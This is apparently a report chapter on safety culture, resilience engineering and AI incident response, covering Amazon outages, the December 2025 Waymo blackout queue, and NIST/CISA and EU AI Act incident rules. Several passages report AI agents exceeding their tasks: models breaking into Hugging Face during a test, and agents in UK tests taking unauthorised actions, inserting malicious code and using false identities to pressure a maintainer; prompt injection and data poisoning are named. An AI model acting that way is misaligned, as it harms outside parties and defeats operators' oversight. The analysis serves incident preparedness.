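Amazon says the cause of the incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems allowed an engineer's error to have a broader effect than it should have. But the engineer was following bad advice from an AI tool, which is consistent with automation bias. An investigator who records only a user error may retrain the engineer without stopping the tool from relying on old wiki pages. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its guidance, so it may have both retrained the engineer and fixed the tool.

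An editor may have deleted the phrase because the evidence did not support it, or a manager may have deleted it because it was bad news about tools that Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that a senior vice president told staff the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, which suggests at least some willingness to discuss the problem internally.

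A similar dispute had arisen in February over Amazon's cloud business. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire reports that Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption, attributed it to human error in setting access permissions, and denied that the second event had happened.

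The outage that caused far more lost orders involved a skipped approval, and the reports do not link it to AI. They do not show whether engineers often skipped that step, so it would be premature to call this a normalisation of deviance. The reset slows work down for only 90 days. A better test of Amazon's culture will be whether engineers still use the approval process when a deadline is close and the extra rules have expired.

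### AI readiness and safety culture among nurses

Very little research has examined whether nurses who are better prepared for AI also work in safer cultures, though surveys might show this. Tawhari, Tumala and Tawhari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Nursing*, screened 3,599 records and included ten studies. In these studies, nurses' knowledge of AI varied, but their attitudes were mostly positive. The nurses wanted structured training and worried about privacy, job losses and reduced empathy.

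Only one of the ten studies measured patient safety culture. It found that people with more knowledge of AI and more favourable attitudes towards it also reported a better safety culture, and attitude had the stronger association. The study surveyed a mixed group of health workers at a single point in time and did not report nurses' results separately. None of the other nine studies tested the relationship, so the absence of null results in the review does not show that the association is consistent.

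A favourable attitude to AI is also a questionable measure of readiness, because an overseer who likes the software may use it well or may check it less. A hospital would learn more by asking whether nurses know where the software fails and whether they have ever rejected its advice.

Interviews give a better idea of what worries nurses. *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 234 registered nurses in six countries. The nurses worried about unreliable output, threats to their professional role and unclear accountability. How much these concerns hindered their use of AI depended on their organisation's readiness, including its training and governance. Wang and colleagues did not measure safety culture. They also acknowledge that the people who analysed the interviews used generative AI at work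 and viewed it positively.

Unclear accountability can make a nurse afraid to voice a doubt or report a near miss. A hospital could reduce that fear by using the three categories of just culture to tell her in advance how it would respond if she missed an AI error.

### How organisations measure culture

Most organisations measure safety culture with a questionnaire. In health care, a common choice is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Staff rate their agreement with statements about topics such as teamwork, staffing, open communication and the response to errors. Analysts calculate the share of positive answers for each topic and compare wards or hospitals. These scores can hide differences between staff groups, since a ward where doctors feel free to speak and nurses do not may get the same score as one where everybody is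 fairly comfortable.

Even a reliable culture score is hard to link to safety. A good culture may prevent accidents, but staff on a ward without accidents may also rate their culture more highly because there have been none. Adequate staffing could improve both culture and safety. If the same person rates both, a good mood or loyalty to the employer may raise both ratings. Serious accidents are also so rare that one hospital may need many years to see a difference.

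Counts of reported errors can also mislead because they depend on how willing staff are to report. When Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital nursing units in the 1990s, she found higher recorded error rates in units with better leadership and relationships, the opposite of what she had expected. The probable reason is that nurses in those units were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. If one ward has 100 near misses with an AI system and reports 10 of them, while another has 40 and reports 20, the second ward will appear twice as dangerous even though it is safer.

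An operating organisation can get around part of this by observing how people act when it already knows whether the AI is wrong. Trainers can plant an AI error in a simulated shift and watch how the senior person responds when someone raises a doubt. The exercise is especially useful if they repeat it with a long queue and a manager asking for results. For real events, the organisation can track how quickly managers answer reported doubts and what happened to each person who stopped the system unnecessarily. If those people later received worse shifts or appraisals, their colleagues will have noticed, even if their answers to the next questionnaire don't show it.

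## Resilience engineering and unplanned conditions

Trainers can include an AI error in a simulated shift only if they have thought of it. In operation, an organisation may also face conditions that no exercise covered, or a familiar problem on a much larger scale than usual. Resilience is the capacity to maintain or restore an essential function when events go beyond what the organisation planned for.

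Resilience engineering became a distinct field after a group of safety researchers met in Sweden in 2004. To prevent a known failure, an engineer identifies the hazard and adds a safeguard. For example, a grid company worried about bad solar forecasts might buy a second forecast. A resilience engineer would ask what the control room could still do if both forecasts were wrong on an evening when the phones had also failed. The answer usually involves spare time, staff and knowledge that can serve many purposes. Managers find these hard to defend in a budget because they look wasteful on an ordinary day.

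### Hollnagel's four potentials

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who helped found resilience engineering, thinks nobody can measure resilience directly, because it appears only in how an organisation performs. He looks instead for four potentials that make good performance more likely. The questions below apply these potentials to a control room that uses an AI system such as TenneT's GridOptions.

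| Potential | What the organisation is able to do | A question for the control room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond | Act on a disturbance, expected or not | If the software produces no plan and a line is close to its limit, when does the operator stop waiting for it? |
| Monitor | Track signs of change in its surroundings and its own work | Who would notice that operators are rejecting twice as many plans as last month? |
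| Learn | Draw useful lessons from experience, including good results | When an operator improved a poor plan and nothing went wrong, how did the next shift find out? |
| Anticipate | Consider threats and changes further ahead | Which new solar park or software update could make the current shortlist of plans useless? |

Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid breaks each potential into more detailed questions. The questions for "respond" include which events the organisation has prepared for, when it last revised that list, how quickly it can act and how long it can keep going. Staff rate each item on a scale from "missing" to "excellent", and an analyst plots the ratings on a radar chart. The organisation repeats the exercise to see what has changed. Because each organisation adapts the questions to its own work, the grid is a poor basis for ranking organisations.

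The ratings are opinions, and averaging them can hide disagreements, which may be the most useful finding. If managers rate the speed of response as excellent and the night shift rates it as deficient, the company should find out why before plotting the results.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined", which is how managers, designers and regulators think staff do a job, from "work as done", which is how staff actually do it while adapting to missing information, interruptions and conflicting goals. He expects the two to differ in any complicated job because no procedure can describe every situation.

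Suppose a grid company's procedure tells operators to compare every switching plan on the dashboard. On busy evenings, an experienced operator looks closely at only two, but she also phones a colleague at the substation to ask whether anything is unusual. The procedure mentions neither habit. Checking only two plans may let a bad one through, but the phone call may be how the company catches errors in its equipment records. If engineers automate the job from the written procedure, they could remove the call without knowing that it mattered.

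An organisation can look for gaps between procedures and actual practice by watching ordinary shifts and asking operators to talk through recent decisions. Operators need the just culture that James Reason recommended if they are to answer honestly. The observer has to judge each adaptation separately, since a shortcut that has always worked may be the start of normalisation of deviance.

### Woods's graceful extensibility

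David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, starts from the idea that every person, team and machine can handle only a limited range of demands. *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018) defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its range when a surprise pushes it to its limit. A brittle system works well up to that limit and then collapses. A planned fallback also has a limit, which at NATS was about 60 flight plans an hour. Woods would ask what the staff could do when they needed to process more.

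Richard Cook and Jens Rasmussen described in 2005 how a hospital "goes solid" when all its intensive-care beds are full. A surgeon may then be unable to start an operation until a patient elsewhere moves, and departments that normally work independently have to wait for each other. Staff can add capacity by using beds in the recovery room or borrowing nurses from another ward. This works only if they see early enough that they are running out of room and the other ward has nurses to lend.

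Woods and Matthieu Branlat described three basic patterns in which such systems break down:

- **Falling behind events.** Problems arrive faster than people can deal with them. Extra effort may hide this for a while, so the eventual collapse looks sudden.
- **Working at cross-purposes.** Each unit does something sensible for its own goals, but together they make the situation worse.
- **Holding on to outdated methods.** People keep using a method that worked before, although conditions have changed.

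### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

All three patterns appeared during a power outage in San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car's software cannot determine what to do, it can request help from a remote assistance agent, who gives advice but does not directly control the vehicle, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

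On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car would sometimes also send an agent a request to confirm that it could go, and wait for the answer.

The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Waymo (2026) filed one, and San Francisco's transport agency filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

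| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
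| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold 10 minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, which the city puts at up to 64. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but it seems to have confused stops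 with cars.

Waymo and the city also disagree about how often first responders had to move a car. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city documented at least four and thinks its staff were too busy to record them all. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was 41 minutes late. The agency accepts that it cannot fully separate the disruption Waymo caused from the effects of the power failure.

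Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days later, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars.

Waymo failed to keep up with events for almost an hour, between the surge in requests and the suspension. The emergency hotline for reporting stuck cars also became slow as more cars got stuck. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and explained that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

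Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car, but many cars waiting at once can block a street. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which made the jam worse. An agent who treats each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first.

The confirmation rule was outdated. Waymo had introduced it out of caution when it first deployed its cars, found that it worked in smaller outages, and kept it as the company grew. Waymo had also received a warning about the hotline. In June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during another emergency without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

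### How quickly a queue forms

A system that works well all afternoon can fail within minutes. Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless cars, and an agent takes one minute to answer each request.

| | Ordinary day | During a blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each car asks for help | Every 2 hours | Every 6 minutes |
| Requests an hour | 500 | 10,000 |
| Agents needed if none ever pauses | 8.3 | 167 |

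An ordinary day brings slightly more work than 8 agents can handle, and the blackout brings enough for about 167. On the ordinary day, 9 agents would be busy 93 percent of the time, and some requests would still wait because they arrive unevenly. A standard queueing formula for random arrivals and answers of varying length gives an average wait of about 70 seconds with 9 agents and about 3 seconds with 12. A manager who looked only at how busy agents were might cut three of the 12 as surplus.

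Now suppose the blackout begins with 12 agents on duty, who together can answer 720 requests an hour. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue can't grow forever. But if each car drives for six minutes between getting an answer and sending its next request, half the fleet will be stationary in under five minutes. The queue levels off with about 930 of the 1,000 cars stationary, each waiting about 77 minutes for an answer.

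The company would do better to reduce the number of requests than to call in ten more agents, which would hardly help. It could, for instance, send the cars a notice that the whole district has lost power. If each car then sent one request an hour, 17 agents could just about keep up. The company could also take cars off the road, since 12 agents can support only about 80 cars at the blackout's request rate. Both measures work best in the first few minutes, before stopped cars have blocked the way to the depot.

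Waymo has not published how often its cars sent confirmation requests that evening or how long they waited for answers, so these numbers do not reconstruct the event. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request took one minute, 70 agents could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or one from each car every 43 minutes. That is more than enough for a normal day if requests are rare, but a surge in one large city could exhaust that capacity.

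Extra remote agents also can't help a car that can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure knocked out mobile networks too. A company that relies on remote help therefore needs cars that can act safely without it, for example by pulling over before they reach a junction.

### What changed after the outage

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. The company could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. These changes address the causes of the December queue quite directly.

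Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator's current rulemaking. The city disagreed, and SFMTA asked the state to require emergency planning that grows with fleet size and to let cities see where and for how long cars had stopped. Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential, which makes it harder for the city to learn from the event.

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules requiring autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions take effect on 1 July 2026.

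Waymo's cars got stuck again three days later, when more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the 4 July fireworks. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that the cars stopped in the resulting gridlock and trapped shuttle buses. The signals still had power, so being able to mark a blackout would not have helped. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove that they could clear stopped cars quickly, reroute during emergencies and handle surges in traffic. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that in the same month the federal road-safety regulator wrote to developers about a trend of driverless cars failing to yield properly to first responders.

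Problems with unusual conditions continued into November. Waymo issued a recall, through a software update, because its cars had difficulty with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one car that tried to pass a police vehicle deliberately slowing all the lanes. Officers had also directed traffic by hand during the December blackout.

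Several Waymo cars also stalled in heavy rain that month, and the company halted its San Francisco service for a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the following week it stopped the service before the next storms arrived. In Hollnagel's terms, Waymo had responded to the first storm and anticipated the second. Stopping early doesn't require knowing exactly how the cars would fail, so it is a more general measure than a software fix for dark signals. However, hospitals and electricity grids can't stop for a day as a taxi company can, so they need ways to extend their capacity to cope while they keep running.

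### Who should take command in a crisis

Deciding to suspend a fleet of cars is a different kind of oversight from approving one car's next move. Sharma and Pursiainen add "human in command" to the three familiar modes of oversight and match each mode to particular infrastructure tasks.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Matching tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human out of the loop | Set safety limits beforehand and take no part in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
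| Human on the loop | Watch the system and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and thresholds within which the AI works | Large infrastructure failures, cyber warfare and disaster recovery |

A person in command can set priorities without operating the controls. In a long blackout, she might decide that hospitals get power before factories and leave the software to work out how. Sharma and Pursiainen give people this role in a crisis because AI may fail when events differ from its training data, and because such choices require political, legal and ethical accountability. They expect organisations to combine modes of oversight and switch between them.

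For road vehicles, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend having a human on the loop in routine operation, and in the loop or in command in an emergency. Events in San Francisco suggest that the choice between in the loop and in command matters a great deal. Agents who confirmed one crossing at a time were in the loop, and the surge overwhelmed them. The suspension was a command decision, which took effect across the fleet without agents approving each car. A grid operator restoring power after a blackout may likewise become a bottleneck if she has to approve hundreds of switching actions separately, as Sharma and Pursiainen's table implies. She could instead approve them in groups, with limits on what the software may do within each group.

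Sharma and Pursiainen argue for human command, but they acknowledge that stress, too much information and cognitive bias impair human judgement in a crisis. Attention becomes more selective, people tolerate less complexity, and they make more mistakes. In a 1981 review of studies of individuals, groups and organisations under threat, the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that threatened organisations tend to take in less information, concentrate authority at the top and fall back on familiar responses. A commander under threat could easily keep using an outdated method. The USS Vincennes crew's mistake about the Iranian airliner is a disastrous example of misjudgement under pressure.

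Other research is more favourable to human judgement. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they rarely compared options. They usually recognised a fire as similar to ones they had fought before, imagined how the obvious response would work, and acted. This is fast and often effective, but it relies on having seen similar situations, and few commanders have seen a thousand cars stop at once or an AI system fail in a way its developers did not expect.

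Sharma and Pursiainen's claim therefore seems stronger for deciding what matters than for working out what is happening. An organisation can help by making some decisions while everyone is calm. A taxi company might agree that it will stop accepting passengers if the average wait for an agent exceeds two minutes, unless the commander gives a reason to continue. It can also keep the commander free of detailed work, such as answering individual requests, so that she can look at the whole city.

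They recommend investing in simulation and exercises, and using software that shows operators only the most relevant information. Such filtering carries a risk in a crisis because the software's designers have to guess beforehand what will be relevant. Their paper is conceptual and does not compare how well crisis teams perform under different modes.

### Can an organisation measure resilience?

Measuring how well a company would cope with something it has not imagined is much harder than counting its accidents. Researchers do not even agree on what "resilience" means. In 2015, Woods distinguished four uses of the word: recovering after a disturbance, withstanding disturbances that designers expected, stretching to cope at the edge of a system's range, and staying adaptable over many years. A company could do well on one and badly on another. Waymo resumed most of its service the next day,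 which looks like a good recovery, but it had coped poorly at the edge of its range the evening before.

Explanations based on resilience can also be circular. If researchers call an organisation resilient because it survived, they can't use its resilience to explain why it survived. Critics make a similar complaint about Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

Hollnagel proposes assessing the potentials before anything happens, but this helps only if higher ratings predict better performance in later disturbances. That is hard to test because serious surprises are rare and no two are alike. An organisation may also rate itself as excellent at anticipating because it lacks the imagination to see what it has missed.

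Direct tests of capacity are less ambitious but more convincing. A taxi company could send its agents a steadily increasing number of simulated requests and record the load at which waiting times start to rise, as well as how long it takes the supervisor to notice, extra help to arrive, and the team to clear the backlog. A hospital could do the same with scans. The results would not measure resilience in general, because a team that copes with twice the usual requests might still fail if the phones stop working. Varying the disturbance without telling staff which one is coming would give a better idea of how far they can adapt.

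### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel extended these ideas in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). He describes Safety-I as the traditional view, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Its practitioners investigate the causes of failures and tend to see people as a source of error. In Safety-II, safety means that as much as possible goes right, and people are a resource because their adjustments keep the work going as conditions change. Hollnagel thinks that if a task succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000, an organisation should study the successes as well as the one failure.

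Nancy Leveson, who edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, strongly disagrees with Hollnagel. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that his Safety-I misdescribes what safety engineers do. Engineers working on missiles and aircraft have tried since the 1950s to identify hazards and design them out before any accident happens, and many of them long ago stopped treating operator error as a sufficient explanation for accidents. In her view, engineers should design the whole system so that people can control it safely, rather than depend on them to adapt to a bad design.

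There is also good reason to be wary of learning from success, because dangerous work can still have a good outcome. Before the Challenger disaster, shuttle flights came back safely with damaged O-rings. A researcher who had studied only their success might have concluded that the engineers were adapting well.

Defenders of Safety-II can reply that Hollnagel intended it to complement Safety-I, so he doesn't ask anyone to stop investigating accidents. His description also fits some workplaces better than aerospace engineering. A hospital whose safety team mostly counts incident reports may well know little about how staff keep its wards running on an ordinary night. Studying successful work also doesn't have to mean admiring it, since an observer can notice a dangerous shortcut before it causes an accident.

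These replies make a stronger case for observing everyday work than for Safety-II as a new theory. The psychologist Dominic Cooper objected in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that supporters of Safety-II had produced little evidence that it improves safety. An organisation that adopts Safety-II should therefore keep its existing hazard analysis.

The San Francisco blackout supports Leveson on an important point, that Waymo could have prevented much of the disruption through ordinary engineering, without any special capacity to handle surprises. Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge", but SFMTA replied that widespread power failures are certain to happen in a city with a history of earthquakes. An analyst using Leveson's method would have asked what happens if a confirmation arrives too late, and a short calculation would have shown that a queue would form. The July gridlock is a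 harder case for her, because nobody can list every reason why a thousand cars might need help at once. Waymo therefore also needs people who watch the queue whatever its cause, and who can take cars off the road before they know that cause.

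## Detecting, containing and reporting an AI incident

An organisation can often stop an AI system without knowing what went wrong, but it needs an explanation before restarting it. In the meantime it has to keep the service going, save the evidence and warn anyone the fault may have harmed. Hospitals and utilities already have routines for broken equipment, cyberattacks and staff mistakes. An AI fault can look like any of these, so the first investigators may look for the wrong cause.

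### One symptom, four explanations

Suppose chlorine at the water company's treatment plant falls below target one Monday night, while the operator is approving doses that the AI system recommends.

| Possible cause | Who probably gets the call | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment fault: a sensor reads too high, or a pump delivers too little | Maintenance | A hand test disagrees with the sensor, or the pump's flow does not match its setting |
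| Cyberattack: somebody has altered the readings or the dose limits | Security | Unexplained logins, or settings that differ from a trusted copy |
| Operator's mistake: she entered a dose she did not intend | Shift manager | The dose in the log differs from the recommendation |
| AI fault: the software recommends too little chlorine for the conditions | Possibly nobody | The readings, pump and settings are all correct, but the recommendation is too low |

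When chlorine falls at a water treatment plant that uses an AI model, each team would test its own explanation first, and no team has the job of testing whether the model lacked data about the water. Suppose the plant switches on Monday to a second reservoir, whose water uses up chlorine faster. The model was trained on very little data about that water. On Tuesday, a maintenance engineer recalibrates the sensor. The plant returns to its usual reservoir the same day and chlorine recovers. He closes the job as a repair, but the fault will come back the next time the plant switches to the second reservoir.

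Causes can also combine. An attacker could feed false readings to a model that then works as its developers intended. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Responders rarely know at the start which kind they are dealing with.

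Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not alert a security team to a change in an AI model's behaviour or to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 gave this warning, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The water company could reduce the risk of misrouting by naming one incident lead, who is told about every fault in equipment that the AI reads from or gives advice about. For each fault, the lead would ask what the software had recommended and whether its version, its inputs or the plant's conditions had changed recently. On that Monday, asking about recent changes would have led them to the reservoir.

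### From the first signal to the restart

The table below applies to the chlorine system, with the duty manager as incident lead.

| Step | Who acts | What must exist beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise | Shift operator, or a process engineer who notices a trend | A check that does not depend on the software, and one number to call |
| Classify severity | Duty manager | A short scale with examples from this plant |
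| Contain or stop | Shift operator, without asking permission | A tested switch, and a list of everything that uses the software's output |
| Preserve evidence | Process engineer and security lead | Logs that the software cannot alter, and a right to the vendor's records |
| Run the fallback | Shift operator, with extra staff if necessary | The earlier dosing rule, and recent practice in using it |
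| Notify | Duty manager, with a compliance officer for the authorities | Contacts, legal deadlines and draft messages |
| Investigate | Specialists in operations, AI and security, under someone who did not approve the system | Access to the vendor's engineers, and time away from other work |
| Restart | Process engineer and water-quality scientist together | Written conditions for restarting |

These steps overlap. The operator should stop the software before the duty manager finishes classifying the incident, and the fallback has to start as soon as the software stops.

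Severity should depend on what could happen next as well as on the harm so far. Low chlorine in a tank that will not supply anyone until morning is less urgent than the same reading in water already on its way to homes. A duty manager who is unsure can start at the higher level and lower it later, but staff will stop taking the scale seriously if most incidents rated as major turn out to be trivial.

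Containment can also go too far. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they cannot tell how far an incident extends. A hospital that switches off every product from one vendor, including its patient records system, could harm more people than the original fault would have. The institute's guidance therefore evaluates AI systems by whether staff can observe what the systems are doing and contain them.

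AI agents are harder to contain than software that only gives advice. Participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that an agent may have access to many tools and services, so isolating one computer may not stop it. The organisation may also have to withdraw the agent's passwords and permissions, which is much faster if it already has a list of them.

Evidence of an AI fault can disappear during the repair. The system may respond differently to similar inputs, so engineers cannot count on reproducing the fault later. They need a record of the exact software version, its inputs and output, and what the operator saw. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers and updates it overnight, the version that failed may be gone by morning. One option is to leave the software running but disconnected, so that engineers can watch it while nobody acts on its advice, but this must not delay the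 switch to the fallback.

Good records also make it easier to find people whom the fault has already affected. Suppose a hospital uses software to check 400 head scans a day and discovers that it has been missing small bleeds for three days. Radiologists would have to review 1,200 scans, which would take 100 hours at five minutes each. If the logs show that the fault affects only one scanner, which produces a fifth of the scans, the review would take 20 hours. If nobody can tell when the fault began, the hospital may have to review every scan since the last update 30 days ago, which would take 1,000 hours, while patients with undetected bleeds wait at home.

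### The ten practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency, is the most detailed official advice so far on incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The three US agencies published it on 16 October 2026. Much of the recent work on such incidents followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*).

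The official term "super intelligence" (SI) in the title can mislead. ExecutiveGov explains that an executive order directs US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, so it covers ordinary AI and does not mean a system more intelligent than people.

The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

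The agencies' definition of a near miss differs from the usual one because a control incident does not have to harm anybody. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, so a safety manager might call this a near miss. Under the American definition it was probably an incident, because the agent had already exceeded its task.

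| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies and their summarisers describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Limit each agent's access, build a fast way to stop it, agree severity scores and run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Watch agents' actions and network use, and keep the logs where agents cannot alter them |
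| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save the model and its rejected actions, pause similar agents and withdraw credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it, and document the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify organisations whose systems the agent compromised, meet legal duties and publish lessons |

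All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision. They add only that the practices "may also apply to deployers", so a hospital or utility is not the main audience. National Law Review nevertheless expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in contracts and lawsuits. In May 2026, before this document appeared, CISA (2026) and partner agencies, including some from four other countries, issued guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents. National Law Review nonetheless calls this document the first government effort to address the risks of AI agents.

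The definition of a control incident excludes most faults that hospitals and utilities are likely to see. If the chlorine software gives bad advice and the operator approves it, no agent has exceeded its instructions. Prompt injection is also excluded, because the agencies treat the attacker's hidden text as an instruction. The distinction makes sense for investigators because the remedies differ, but staff on shift see the same strange behaviour either way. They should take the same first steps and classify the incident only once someone knows the cause.

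NIST may fill part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and Part B could cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B would probably be more useful to a hospital than the ten practices are. NIST also plans to develop common severity scores for control incidents, but until it does, each organisation has to write its own.

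### Do the practices neglect the victims?

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and not for the organisations that the laboratories' agents reach. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the agencies' main audience.

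This criticism is partly right. The agencies advise developers to open a channel for reports from affected third parties, notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the document mostly discusses victims as people a developer should contact. It gives them much less help in detecting an agent, saving their own logs or withdrawing access that the developer does not control.

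The TechRadar article recommends ten steps for potential victims. For example, a company should keep an inventory of the agents it uses and the access each has, make sure that developers know whom to contact, and check an agent's account of its own actions. Mitiga has a commercial interest in selling such help, but these precautions are inexpensive. Even a hospital that uses no AI agents needs a contact point, because somebody else's agent could reach its systems.

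### Reporting deadlines under Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has chosen binding deadlines. Under Article 73 of its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There is also a latest date, which depends on the harm:

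| Type of serious incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

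The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This stops the provider from destroying evidence by fixing the software first, but it need not stop a hospital from switching the system off.

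An operating organisation that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the Article 73 duties itself. The deadlines start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A vendor could therefore lose much of its two-day deadline while a utility is still deciding whom to call, which is a good reason to name a contact in the contract.

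The word "irreversible" could exclude many infrastructure failures. On a plain reading, a blackout that engineers reverse the same evening may not qualify for the two-day limit, although it could still be a serious incident if it harmed somebody's health. It is also unclear when a company becomes "aware" of an AI incident if it mistook the incident for a broken sensor. Other laws may matter more in practice. For some products, including medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate safety laws already require reports of physical harm. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also requires many utilities to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

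Article 73's original start date was 2 August 2026. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it should have practical effect from the same postponed dates as Articles 14 and 26, which are 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and similar products. The exemption for older systems will generally cover the Article 73 duty too.

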